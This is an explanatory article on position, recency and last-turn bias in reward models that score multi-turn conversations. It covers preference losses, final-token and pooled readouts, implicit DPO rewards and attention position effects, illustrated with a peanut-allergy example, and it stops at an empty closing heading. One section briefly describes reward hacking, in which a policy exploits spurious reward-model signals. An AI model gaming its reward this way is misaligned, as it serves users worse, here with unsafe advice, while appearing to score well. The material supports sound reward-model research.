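# Position, recency and last-turn bias in reward models that score long conversations

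## What a reward model does with a conversation

Developers train a reward model on preferences so that it can rate a chatbot's reply or a whole conversation. They use it mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which teaches a language model qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as a helpful tone. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks the method into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions. Next, they collect preferences and train a reward model on them. Then they let the language model write replies, rate those replies with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards higher ratings. RLHF is now one of several training stages, and where a program can check an answer, developers often use that check as the reward. They still rely on preferences for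 style and anything else that a program can't check.

Long conversations are harder to rate because the reward model has to reduce many turns to one number, and some turns may affect that number more than others. Recency bias means that later turns influence the score more than their relevance warrants. Last-turn bias is the extreme case, in which the last reply largely determines the score regardless of what came before it.

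Wu's (2025) survey *Sailing by the Stars* distinguishes scalar reward models, which output a single number through a small layer on top of a language model, from generative ones, which write a critique or a verdict. Researchers usually call a language model used in the second way an LLM judge. A bias in LLM judges is a reason to check scalar models for the same bias, but it doesn't prove they have it.

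### Collecting preference pairs

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected preferences in dialogue. A crowdworker asks the model for help with a task. At each of the model's turns, the worker sees two replies, picks the more helpful and honest one, and continues the chat from there. A typical conversation yields about four comparisons. For a separate harmlessness dataset, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The first batch held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. The researchers discarded comparisons in which the worker had only the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally.

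A preference pair is two replies to the same history, with one marked as better. The history is everything in the conversation before the reply, including the user's latest message. To collect pairs faster for InstructGPT, an early assistant model, OpenAI had labellers rank between four and nine replies to each prompt, which gave between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

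The human preference labels used to train reward models are noisy. OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time. Bai and colleagues also mention that workers often preferred replies with broken web links. Workers who don't open links may not reread earlier turns either, though that is a guess.

Reading the earlier turns can change which reply is better. For example, a conversation might have eight turns, each made up of one user message and the reply to it. In turn 1, a user planning a hiking weekend mentions a peanut allergy. Turns 2 to 7 are about boots, trains and the weather. In turn 8, the user asks for a snack to pack. Reply A suggests apple slices with sunflower-seed butter, and reply B suggests apple slices with peanut butter. The replies are equally long and friendly, and judged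 on turn 8 alone, they are equally good. A is better, and B is dangerous, only because of the allergy mentioned in turn 1.

Published benchmarks include similar cases. *MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of multi-turn conversation, includes a chat in which the model must account for a nut allergy when it later gives advice about an evening out. In *Keep It InMind* (2026), a user with a tree-nut allergy asks about macarons, which contain almond flour. GPT-5-mini warned the user when the allergy was in its context, while a system working from stored memories failed to apply the allergy to the request. Both benchmarks test models that write replies. A reward model only has to compare finished replies, but it must also connect the old fact to the new request.

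### From choices to a score

A scalar reward model starts out as a language model. Developers replace the layer that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) with a small layer that outputs a number. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the standard recipe uses only the output at the final token.

The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects these numbers to the workers' choices. Write *h* for the history and *r*(*h*, *A*) for the score of reply A given that history. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then

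$$P(A \succ B \mid h) = \sigma\big(r(h,A) - r(h,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(h,A) - r(h,B))}}$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When A is the better reply, the difference inside the brackets is the reward gap: the score of the better reply minus the score of the worse one. A gap of 0 means a coin toss. A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that people pick the better reply, a gap of 2 to 88%, and a gap of 3 to 95%. If the gap is −2, the model gives the better reply only a 12% chance.

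Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair it minimises the loss −log σ(gap), which is 0.69 at a gap of 0, 0.13 at a gap of 2 and 2.13 at a gap of −2. The size of the loss's slope, 1 − σ(gap), determines how strongly the pair affects the model. It is 0.88 for a misjudged pair with a gap of −2, but only 0.12 for a pair that the model already separates correctly with a gap of 2.

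The loss depends only on differences between scores, so anything the shared history adds equally to both scores cancels out. A single score therefore has no meaning on its own. In the peanut case, a score of 3.1 for reply B would mean something only in comparison with reply A's score. OpenAI's team could shift all of its reward model's scores by a constant, so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero, without changing any prediction.

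Bai and colleagues checked whether the gaps match real choices. The match was very good for a model trained on helpfulness data alone, while the gaps were slightly too small for one trained on both datasets. They also measured accuracy by turn and found it somewhat higher at the first exchange and nearly constant afterwards. This is weak evidence that the scores depend on early turns. If the reply and the latest message are enough to settle most pairs, a reward model that made no use of turn 1 would produce the same flat curve, and its errors would be in the few pairs that resemble the peanut case.

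### How the score steers training

In the reinforcement learning step for InstructGPT, the system draws a prompt, the language model writes one reply, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends. An algorithm called PPO then changes the language model so as to raise, on average,

$$r(h,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid h)}{\pi_0(y \mid h)}$$

Here *y* is the reply, π is the language model being trained, and π₀ is the copy it started from. The second term penalizes π for drifting from π₀, and β sets the size of the penalty. Another variant adds a term that maintains the model's performance on ordinary text. Developers can also use the score outside training, by sampling several replies and keeping the one with the highest score. Bai and colleagues did this while collecting data, most often with 16 samples.

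Training passes errors in the score on to the language model. Suppose the reward model scores reply B half a point above reply A, perhaps because peanut butter is the more familiar snack. Training then makes the language model more likely to suggest peanut butter to a user who has mentioned the allergy. The drift penalty limits the size of this change, but it contains no information about allergies.

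*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes reward hacking, in which a reward model can inherit signals unrelated to preference from its underlying language model and amplify them until the score follows spurious patterns. Bai and colleagues tested for this kind of overfitting. They split their data in half, trained one reward model on each half, ran reinforcement learning against one of them and graded the results with the other. The two reward models roughly agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. Beyond that point, the one used in training gave higher scores than the independent one. This test can detect quirks specific to one half of the data, but it would miss faults common to both, such as any neglect of early turns that comes from the way the pairs were collected.

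### Scoring a reply and scoring a conversation

People ask reward models to do two different jobs, and the same behaviour can be right in one and wrong in the other.

In reply scoring, the reward model scores the last reply given a fixed history. The last reply should weigh heavily because it is the only thing that differs between the candidates. The fault to look for is a score that ignores the part of the history that determines whether the reply fits. In the peanut case, a model with this fault would give the same reward gap between A and B with or without the remark in turn 1. Most RLHF uses reply scoring. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) observes that most preference-based training treats every task as a single turn, and that the simplest way to apply such training to dialogue is to train on the last turn with the history as context.

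Two LLM-judge prompts in *SKG-Eval* (2026) illustrate the requirement. The turn-only prompt shows GPT-4o the user's current message and the reply, and asks for a rating from 1 to 5. The history-aware prompt shows the whole conversation and asks for a rating of the last reply only, with consistency with the conversation among the criteria. A and B deserve the same rating under the turn-only prompt because it leaves out the allergy, but B deserves a low rating under the history-aware prompt. A reward model with strong last-turn bias receives the whole conversation but scores the reply as if it had seen only the last turn.

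Conversation scoring should rate the whole exchange. In a variation of the example, the assistant recommends a trail mix with peanuts for the train in turn 4, the user does not notice, and the assistant gives the safe reply A in turn 8. A second conversation is identical except that the suggestion in turn 4 is harmless. The second conversation is clearly better. Scoring only the last turn is a mistake because it gives both conversations the same score.

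*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) argues for judging whole conversations. When a chatbot asks for more details instead of answering, a rater cannot tell whether that was wise without seeing the user's reply and how the chatbot uses it. Similarly, a seller's opening price may seem too high in that turn but prove to be a good move by the end of the conversation. In a simulated lesson between a teacher and a student, the paper's methods for learning from preferences between full conversations outperformed single-turn baselines. Giving late turns a lot of weight need not be a bias. If the seller's aim is a good sale, the turn that contains the final price should count heavily. Recency bias therefore has to mean giving late turns more influence than their relevance warrants, and identifying it requires first establishing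 how relevant those turns are.

Some evaluation work separates judging a single reply from judging the whole conversation. *InterMT* (2025), which covers conversations that mix text and images, reports LLM judges' agreement with people separately for local and global settings. Its global prompt calls for scores on the whole conversation, including one for context awareness. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of multi-turn methods, also describes a shift in training from optimising single replies to optimising entire conversations.

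Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *MUSIC* that common preference datasets consist mostly of single-turn pairs and of multi-turn pairs that differ only in the final turn. Such pairs suit reply scoring, but they give a reward model little to learn from about quality across a whole conversation. This limitation comes from the data, since the Bradley–Terry loss works just as well with the scores of two conversations as with the scores of two replies.

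Li and colleagues' remedy is to generate pairs of conversations that differ at many turns. Gemini 1.5 Pro plays both user and assistant for up to five simulated turns. In the version meant to be worse, the assistant makes up a slightly different request at every turn and answers that instead of what the user asked. They trained one reward model based on Gemma-2-9B on about 73,000 existing pairs plus about 31,000 of these new ones, and another on the existing pairs alone. Each model then picked the best of 2, 4 or 8 candidate replies at each turn of three-turn conversations. Gemini 1.5 Pro, this time as judge, preferred the conversations guided by the model trained with the extra data. On RewardBench, a mostly single-turn test of reward models, the extra data raised accuracy from 85.7% to 87.2%.

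This supports the idea that the usual pairs leave something out, but it does not show that last-turn bias has been fixed. The worse conversation is worse at every simulated turn, including the last, so a reward model could learn to pick the better conversation in many of these pairs using only the final exchange. The guided conversations test how replies are scored at each step, and the whole conversation is judged only at the end. The same Gemini model wrote the extra data and judged the outcome, and three turns are far from a long conversation, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

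### Other meanings of "position bias" and "recency bias"

Both terms already have other meanings in work on LLM judges. "Position bias" there usually means favouring an answer for its place in the comparison, for example because it came first. *MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports this bias in LLM judges of spoken dialogues, and Li and colleagues guarded against it by having each pair of conversations judged twice, with the order swapped. It cannot arise in a scalar reward model that scores each reply separately. For such a model, the problem is where information appears within a single conversation.

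"Recency bias" can also mean a preference for answers labelled with newer dates, which would be the same in a one-turn conversation. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave LLM judges 100 pairs of answers to factual questions, with one answer in each pair labelled as written in 2025 and the other in 1950. GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72% of pairs when it had the newer date and in 42% when the labels were swapped. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash were 58% and 42%. None of the judges' written justifications mentioned the dates.

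## Reading the score from the final token

A scalar reward model computes its score from the vector at the final token, which comes at the end of the last reply. This position doesn't explain last-turn bias on its own, because the vector can hold information from anywhere in the conversation. The design does limit when the model can compare a reply with the turns before it.

### From tokens to a score

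The software first joins the history and the reply into one text and splits it into tokens. If the text exceeds the input limit, the beginning of the conversation can be lost. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Everyone Deserves A Reward*, trained reward models partly on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They allowed 512 tokens per input and cut longer inputs from the beginning to keep as much of the reply as possible. If the hiking conversation ran to 800 tokens, this rule would delete the first 288, probably including the peanut allergy. This would cause a recency bias regardless of which token the score comes from. Recent limits are much higher. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, trained a reward model for text, images and video with up to 24,576 tokens.

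The tokens then pass through a decoder-only transformer, the usual architecture for chatbots. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on how language models generate text, describes the transformer's output as a matrix with *d* columns, in which each row is the model's internal vector for one token. In Molmo2-4B, the model that Yang and colleagues started from, *d* is 2,560. To predict the next token, a language model multiplies only the last row by a large output matrix, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary.

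In a reward model, the small layer that takes this matrix's place is a single row of weights, which *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the insides of reward models, calls a score head. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) gives the standard formula, which amounts to

$$r = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h}_{\text{last}}$$

Here **w** is the row of weights and **h**<sub>last</sub> (distinct from the history *h*) is the vector at the last token. Training software often processes several conversations together and pads the shorter ones, so "last" means the last token that isn't padding. In many models that token is a special end-of-text marker rather than a word of the reply.

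### What the last position can use

The transformer builds its vectors layer by layer. In each layer, attention lets a position gather information from other positions. In simplified form, with one attention head, position *t* receives

$$\mathbf{a}_t = \sum_{i \le t} \alpha_{t,i}\, \mathbf{v}_i$$

where **v**<sub>i</sub> is the information available from position *i* and α<sub>t,i</sub> is the attention weight that position *t* gives it. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The condition *i* ≤ *t* is the causal mask, which stops a position from using anything that comes after it. For the last token, nothing comes after, so the sum covers the whole conversation.

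Reading the score from the final token doesn't require large attention weights on nearby tokens. For example, a model's last position could gather information only from the word "allergy" in turn 1, and **w** could respond only to that information. The score would then have an extreme first-turn bias, even though it would still be read from the final token. Whether attention in real models favours nearby tokens is a separate question about how they encode position.

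Chatbots also choose each word from the vector at the last position, yet they can use older information, as GPT-5-mini did when it caught the allergy in the macaron example. A reward model built on a capable language model starts out with the same mechanisms, but preference training may not teach it to use them for scoring.

The loss applies only at the last token, but training also changes how the model processes earlier tokens because the error signal travels back through the attention weights.

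*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* describes reward models trained from seven base models on a public set of preference pairs. At the end of the replies, the standard models picked the better one in 83.9% to 93.5% of pairs. When the same score head read the vectors halfway through the replies, accuracy was only 48.0% to 60.1%, close to chance. The head had never been trained to produce a useful score at the halfway point, so this low accuracy doesn't mean that the final scores ignored the first half of the replies.

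The paper's alternative method adds loss terms that push the output at every token of the reply towards the final score. For Qwen3-32B, this raised halfway accuracy from 60.1% to 88.9% and left final accuracy almost unchanged, at 93.6%. Much of the information that separated the replies was therefore available by the middle. Halfway accuracy rose far less for Qwen3-1.7B, from 52.3% to 57.6%.

Scores at every token can show where a reply goes wrong. In one example from the paper, a reply lists the first ten Fibonacci numbers but has 10 where 8 should be. The alternative model's running score drops sharply at the error, while the standard model's is mostly noise. In the peanut case, a good running score would probably drop at the word "peanut" in reply B. That drop would occur in turn 8, but the reason for it is in turn 1, so we can't tell from a running score alone which turn mattered.

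Attention weights have the same problem. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) divides the final reward among the tokens of a reply according to the reward model's attention weights when it predicts the score. This gives the language model more detailed feedback during training. But a position in turn 8 may already contain information from turn 1, so a large weight on that position doesn't show where the information started.

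### What causal masking rules out

The causal mask fixes the vectors of the history before the reply comes in. Replies A and B share a history, so the vectors at all history positions are identical in both cases. The reward gap is

$$r(h,A) - r(h,B) = \mathbf{w} \cdot \big(\mathbf{h}_{\text{last}}^{A} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{last}}^{B}\big)$$

and any difference between the two final vectors must arise at the tokens of the replies or at the end marker. The model can't go back to turn 1 and reinterpret it in light of a reply.

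In the peanut case, the comparison could start with turn 1, where the model has to represent the allergy in a form that later positions can find, before anyone has mentioned snacks. When the user asks for a snack in turn 8, positions in that message can gather the allergy from turn 1, so that their vectors represent a request for a snack without peanuts. All of this happens before the reply, so it is the same for A and B.

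When the model reaches the word "peanut" in reply B, attention can bring in the allergy from turn 1 or from the user's latest message, and later layers can register the conflict. Reply A has sunflower-seed butter at this point, so it produces no conflict. If the model doesn't make the comparison at "peanut", it can still do so at the final position by attending to both the allergy and the ingredient. No tokens follow, so a conflict missing from the final vector can't affect the score.

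The conflict can also reach the final vector but have little effect on the score. Suppose the vector has just two numbers, one for general quality and one for conflict with the user's needs. Reply A has the vector (2, 0) and reply B has (2, 1). If **w** is (1, −3), the scores are 2 and −1, and the gap of 3 corresponds to a 95% chance that people prefer A. If **w** is (1, −0.2), the scores are 2 and 1.8, and the chance falls to 55%. The vectors contain the same information about the allergy in both cases, but in the second it barely changes the score. Real models spread this information over many numbers, but the score still depends only on the part of the final vector in the direction of **w**.

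*Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026) criticises most RLHF systems for compressing the reward model's rich internal representation into one number. The compression is less drastic than it sounds for a long conversation. Positions in the reply can use the stored vectors of earlier tokens directly, so the final vector only has to hold the results of comparing the reply with earlier turns, not a summary of all eight turns.

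A vector of 2,560 numbers should have enough room to represent a single allergy, but a long planning session with dozens of user requirements could be harder to score. The model has a fixed number of layers in which to find the relevant requirements and check the reply against them, and a small violation could be hard to detect in a final vector that also has to represent other qualities.

### Averaging over more tokens

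Mean pooling replaces the last vector with the average of many vectors. In reply scoring, this increases the influence of early turns much less than one might expect.

Suppose that the history has *n<sub>h</sub>* tokens, both replies have *n* tokens, and a linear head scores the average over everything. Let **S**<sub>A</sub> and **S**<sub>B</sub> be the sums of the vectors in the two replies. The history's vectors are the same on both sides and cancel out, which leaves

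$$r(h,A) - r(h,B) = \frac{\mathbf{w} \cdot (\mathbf{S}_A - \mathbf{S}_B)}{n_h + n}$$

As with the final-token readout, the allergy can affect the gap only through the vectors in the replies. A longer history also shrinks the gap. With 1,980 tokens of history and 20 tokens of reply, each reply token contributes one two-thousandth of its value to the average. Larger weights could make up for this at one conversation length, but they would be too large for shorter conversations. Averaging over the reply alone avoids the dilution.

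Mean pooling is more clearly useful for scoring conversations. In the trail-mix example, the two conversations have different vectors in turn 4. An average over the whole conversation includes that difference directly, while a final-token readout includes it only if later positions have carried it forward.

Miao, Liang and Du (2026), in *AdaJudge*, argue that last-token pooling often misses flaws earlier in a text, while mean pooling can dilute the evidence. They trained reward models with each readout on about 40,500 human preference pairs, keeping the base model, the data and the loss the same. They tested them on RM-Bench, which covers chat, maths, code and safety, and on JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, maths and code. Overall accuracy, in per cent, was:

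| Base model | RM-Bench, last token | RM-Bench, mean | JudgeBench, last token | JudgeBench, mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 58.0 | 54.7 | 55.1 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 67.6 | 69.4 | 62.3 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.3 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 63.4 |

Mean pooling scored slightly higher than the last token on JudgeBench each time, but the better choice on RM-Bench depended on the base model. On RM-Bench's hardest pairs, mean pooling scored 43.6% and the last token 34.8% with Qwen3-8B, while with Phi-3.5-mini mean pooling scored 29.4% and the last token 34.7%.

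The results by subject are no more consistent. With Qwen3-4B, mean pooling did better than last-token pooling on safety, at 85.8% against 80.8%. When Miao and colleagues added extra transformer blocks before the readout, last-token pooling did better, at 84.7% against 77.0%. If last-token pooling were generally worse at detecting early flaws, we would expect more consistent results. Neither benchmark groups its pairs by where the flaw occurs, so these scores can't test the claim directly.

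Attention pooling is a compromise. A small scoring layer assigns a weight to each token's vector, and the weighted average goes to the reward head. Miao and colleagues found that, with the extra blocks in place, attention pooling reached 69.5% on RM-Bench and 65.1% on JudgeBench, against 67.4% and 64.3% for mean pooling. Their full system, which chooses a mixture of last-token, mean and attention pooling for each input, reached 70.8% and 66.0%.

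In that system, the last-token part received little weight on average. Miao and colleagues take this as a sign that the last vector is generally insufficient once richer evidence is available. But attention pooling can also draw on the last token, so a low weight on the separate last-token part doesn't show that the last position is unimportant.

### Adding the first token

Yang and colleagues compared five readouts in a different setting, where the model takes a prompt and several candidate replies in one pass, with a separator between replies, and gives each reply a score. The score for a later reply can therefore depend on earlier ones, and they shuffled the order of replies during training to prevent a position bias. For the comparison, they trained Molmo2-4B on 73,000 of their 436,000 preference samples and tested it on four image benchmarks and two video benchmarks.

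The last token of each reply gave the highest average accuracy, 64.8%, with mean pooling at 64.6%. Placing the first and last vectors side by side gave 63.4%, adding them gave 63.3%, and subtracting one from the other gave 62.7%. The last token's lead over mean pooling is tiny. One of the six benchmarks has only 240 items, so three different answers on it would move the average by 0.2 points.

The variants that include the first token are more informative about the use of history. Because of the causal mask, the vector at a reply's first token contains information about only that token and what came before it, so adding this vector gives the reward head fairly direct access to the context. This might have helped if the last token's vector had lost important context, but average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.1 points. The tests used questions about images and videos, so this is only weak evidence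 about whether the last vector retains a remark made seven turns earlier.

Other systems also pool over several positions. *IntelliAsk* (2026), which trains models to ask good research questions, includes a reward model that applies attention pooling to the last 50 output tokens. Each of those tokens can carry information from everything before it, so the score can still reflect earlier parts of the conversation.

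*From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (Han, Shan and colleagues, 2026) combines vectors with attention maps from a whole maths solution. Shuffling the attention information lowered the reward model's ranking accuracy from 78.55% to 62.54% with one base model and from 85.33% to 75.72% with a larger one. These drops show that the reward model uses the attention information, but the test doesn't compare the model with a final-token readout.

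None of these experiments compares readouts on long dialogues or breaks down the results by number of turns. A useful experiment would be to train the same base model with different readouts on the same multi-turn pairs, then test each version on pairs like the peanut case, in which an early remark determines which reply is better.

### The implicit reward

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained model still defines a reward for any reply. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, call this the implicit reward. Written as a sum over the tokens *y*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub> and so on of reply *y*, it is

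$$r(h,y) = \beta \sum_k \log \frac{\pi(y_k \mid h, y_{<k})}{\pi_0(y_k \mid h, y_{<k})}$$

Here π is the trained model, π₀ is normally the model before preference training, *y*<sub>&lt;k</sub> is the part of the reply before token *k*, and β is a fixed scale. Each term measures how much training has raised or lowered the probability of one token. The score is the sum of these terms over the reply's tokens only, so it doesn't come from any single position. The conversation history affects the score through the probabilities, which are all conditional on it.

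Suppose that, after "apple slices with", training has lowered the probability of "peanut" from 20% to 2% and raised that of "sunflower" from 10% to 30%. The terms for these words are −2.3 and 1.1. If β is 1 and the other terms have the same sum in both replies, A's reward is 3.4 higher than B's.

Now suppose the original model had already accounted for the allergy, giving "peanut" 2% and "sunflower" 30%, and training changed neither. Both terms and the gap between them are then 0, so the implicit reward rates the two replies equally, even though the language model is much more likely to suggest the safe snack. An implicit reward can therefore fail to reflect an early turn even when the underlying model uses that turn well.

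Implicit rewards also tend to generalise less well. Razin and colleagues trained both types of reward model from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same preference data and the same loss. Models with a linear head did better when the replies were paraphrased or translated, while implicit rewards did about as well or better when the subject changed to maths or code. They attribute the difference to the implicit reward's heavier reliance on the exact tokens in a reply. Raising the reward of one reply may leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged, or even lower it. A model that had learned to penalise "peanut butter" after a user mentioned a peanut allergy might fail to penalise "satay sauce".

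*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* found that implicit rewards picked the better full reply in 78.2% to 84.4% of pairs, always less often than the standard reward model built on the same base model. Halfway through the replies, however, implicit rewards picked the better one in 73.6% to 79.8% of pairs, compared with 48.0% to 60.1% for the standard models. An implicit reward is a running sum of log-probability ratios, which is already informative mid-reply, whereas a standard score head is trained to score only the end.

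## How attention depends on position

A scalar reward model normally keeps the causal mask, position encoding and connections between layers of the language model it started from. Preference training can change the weights that control attention, but if the language model makes poor use of a remark in turn 1, the reward model may start with the same weakness.

Researchers have studied position effects mainly in language models that answer questions or continue dialogues, not in reward models.

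### From relevance to attention weights

In each layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value for every token. These are three vectors: the query represents what a position needs, the key represents what a position offers, and the value is the information it passes on. The score *s*<sub>t,i</sub> measures how well the query at position *t* matches the key at position *i*. The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights:

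$$\alpha_{t,i} = \frac{e^{s_{t,i}}}{\sum_{j \le t} e^{s_{t,j}}}, \qquad s_{t,i} = \frac{\mathbf{q}_t \cdot \mathbf{k}_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here *d<sub>k</sub>* is the number of entries in a query or key. The formula doesn't include distance, so two tokens with the same key get the same weight wherever they are.

Some position encodings add a distance penalty to the attention score. ALiBi, which the open model MPT-30B uses, subtracts *m*(*t* − *i*) from the score, where *m* sets the strength of the penalty.

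Suppose the hiker mentions the peanut allergy in turn 1 and again in turn 8. At the final token, the two mentions match the query equally well, but one is 700 tokens back and the other is 10 tokens back. If we ignore all other tokens, the weights are:

| Penalty per token | Penalty on early mention | Penalty on late mention | Weight of early mention | Weight of late mention |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
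| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 33% | 67% |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

A better match can make up for distance. To receive equal attention, the early mention would need a score 0.69 higher with the smaller penalty and 6.9 higher with the larger one. In the original peanut case, the allergy comes up only once, so it competes with tokens about boots and trains, which should match the query less well.

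Long conversations also dilute attention even without a distance penalty. If the allergy token has an attention score of 5 and every other token has a score of 0, the allergy token gets 16% of the weight in an 800-token conversation and 2% in an 8,000-token one. This happens wherever the allergy appears, so a drop in accuracy as conversations get longer doesn't by itself show a position bias.

### Rotary position embeddings

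Many current models, including the Qwen family, use rotary position embeddings (RoPE). RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. When the model multiplies a query by a key, only the difference between their angles matters, so the score depends on the distance between the tokens. For a pair that pointed in the same direction before rotation, the contribution to the score is proportional to

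$$\cos\big((t-i)\,\theta\big)$$

where θ is the rotation per token. Each pair has its own θ. According to Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, the slowest rotation is typically around 1/10,000 of a radian per token. Over 700 tokens, that lowers the contribution by only about 0.2%. Over 10,000 tokens, it lowers it by 46%.

The contribution of a faster pair, rotating at 0.01 radians per token, changes sign by 314 tokens and returns to its full value at about 628. RoPE as a whole therefore doesn't have to favour nearby tokens at every distance. Wu and colleagues proved that RoPE does favour them when a model relies only on the slowest pair, a simplification based on earlier evidence that language models mainly use slow rotations. Even then, the decay is much gentler than ALiBi's. It should matter little in an 800-token chat, but it could matter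 in a conversation that runs to tens of thousands of tokens.

### Influence over many layers

The attention weights in one layer are a poor measure of how much a token influences the final vector, because later layers pass on information that earlier layers have already moved between positions.

If three tokens have no position encoding and each position attends equally to itself and all earlier positions, the last position is an equal mix of the three tokens after one layer. After two layers, the mix is 61% the first token, 28% the second and 11% the third. The first token's share grows because every position attends to it, while only the last position attends to the third.

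Wu and colleagues proved that with attention alone, under some technical conditions, this continues with depth until the last position depends only on the first token. They also worked out what happens when a distance penalty pulls the other way. Over *T* layers, the distance at which a token has the most influence is roughly

$$x^* = \frac{T}{e^m - 1}$$

With 36 layers and a penalty of 0.01, influence peaks about 3,600 tokens back. In an 800-token conversation, the earliest tokens would therefore have the most influence, even though the same penalty gave the late mention of the allergy 99.9% of the weight in a single layer. A penalty of 1 would move the peak to about 21 tokens back.

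Real transformers also have residual connections, which add each position's previous vector to attention's output. If each layer in the three-token example keeps half of the old vector and takes the other half from attention, the last position's final vector is 32% first token, 24% second and 44% third, so the middle token now has the least influence.

*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into a theory of three forces. Repeated causal masking shifts influence towards the start, while residual connections and position encodings that favour recent tokens shift it towards the end. To test the theory, the researchers measured how sensitive the next-token predictions of ten pretrained models were to each input token, mostly on texts of 256 tokens. The measured curves were often U-shaped. The theory's average error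 in matching them was 0.09, where 0 is a perfect match, compared with 0.62 for a theory with attention alone.

These curves describe influence on the last position, from which a scalar reward model also computes its score. But Herasimchyk and colleagues leave open how the curves relate to failures on actual tasks.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, argues that the U-shape exists before any training. He gave a 24-layer Qwen2 model random weights and measured how much each of 2,048 input tokens influenced the final vector. The first and last tokens had far more influence than those in the middle, and removing RoPE made almost no difference. The pretrained model still had the broad U-shape, but with sharp peaks added. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, the peaks fell on the boundaries between excerpts. Boundaries between chat turns might produce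 similar peaks, but he tested only documents.

Chowdhury doesn't rule out that training could overcome the U-shape, and he doesn't claim that his measure of influence predicts whether a model can find a fact. Experiments by Wu and colleagues suggest that training data also affect which positions a model favours. They trained small attention networks to find the item in a list that matched a query and give its label. When the matching item could be anywhere in the training lists, deeper networks favoured early items. When it was always either first or last, networks with position encodings learned to do well at both ends and worse in the middle. The other kinds of training data they tried didn't produce this pattern.

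*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites work that attributes the U-shaped accuracy curve largely to the kinds of retrieval that training requires. The architecture probably biases the model toward the beginning and end of the input, and training then determines how much of that bias remains in a given task.

### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token, often the first in the input, that draws a lot of attention regardless of its meaning. A common explanation is that softmax weights must add up to 1, so a position with nothing useful to gather still has to put its weight somewhere. Wu and colleagues cite experiments in which replacing softmax with ReLU, a function that can set a weight to exactly zero, made sinks weaker. In their own theory, the first token is usually the sink because it is the only one that every other position can attend to.

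Sinks make it easy to overestimate how much a model uses turn 1. The hiking conversation might begin with a start marker, followed by the user's message about the allergy. If the marker draws 40% of the attention and the word "allergy" draws 0.1%, the total for turn 1 looks high even though the model barely uses the allergy. The marker may also contribute little to the final vector, because attention multiplies each weight by a value, which can be small.

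### Lost in the middle

The best-known evidence that these effects harm performance comes from *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). Liu and colleagues gave language models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages per question. Only one passage contained the answer, and the others were plausible distractors on related subjects. The researchers moved the answer passage to different positions and kept everything else the same.

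With 20 passages, or about 3,000 tokens for most of the models, accuracy in per cent was:

| Model | No passages | Answer in passage 1 | Passage 5 | Passage 10 | Passage 15 | Passage 20 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 |
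| LongChat-13B (16K) | 35.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse with the answer in passage 10 than with no passages. Claude-1.3 varied much less, by about 4 points between its best and worst positions. GPT-3.5-Turbo and LongChat did best when the answer came first, so the results don't show a general preference for recent text.

A second experiment removed most of the language by giving the models a list of random keys, each paired with a random value, and asking for the value of one key. Claude-1.3 was almost perfect. The 16K version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% accuracy at its worst position in a list of 300 pairs. When Liu and colleagues put the requested key before the list as well as after it, accuracy rose to 100%. But in the passage experiment, repeating the question before the passages barely changed the overall pattern.

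A reward model works under the harder arrangement, because the reply it has to check always comes after the history.

### Newer models and longer inputs

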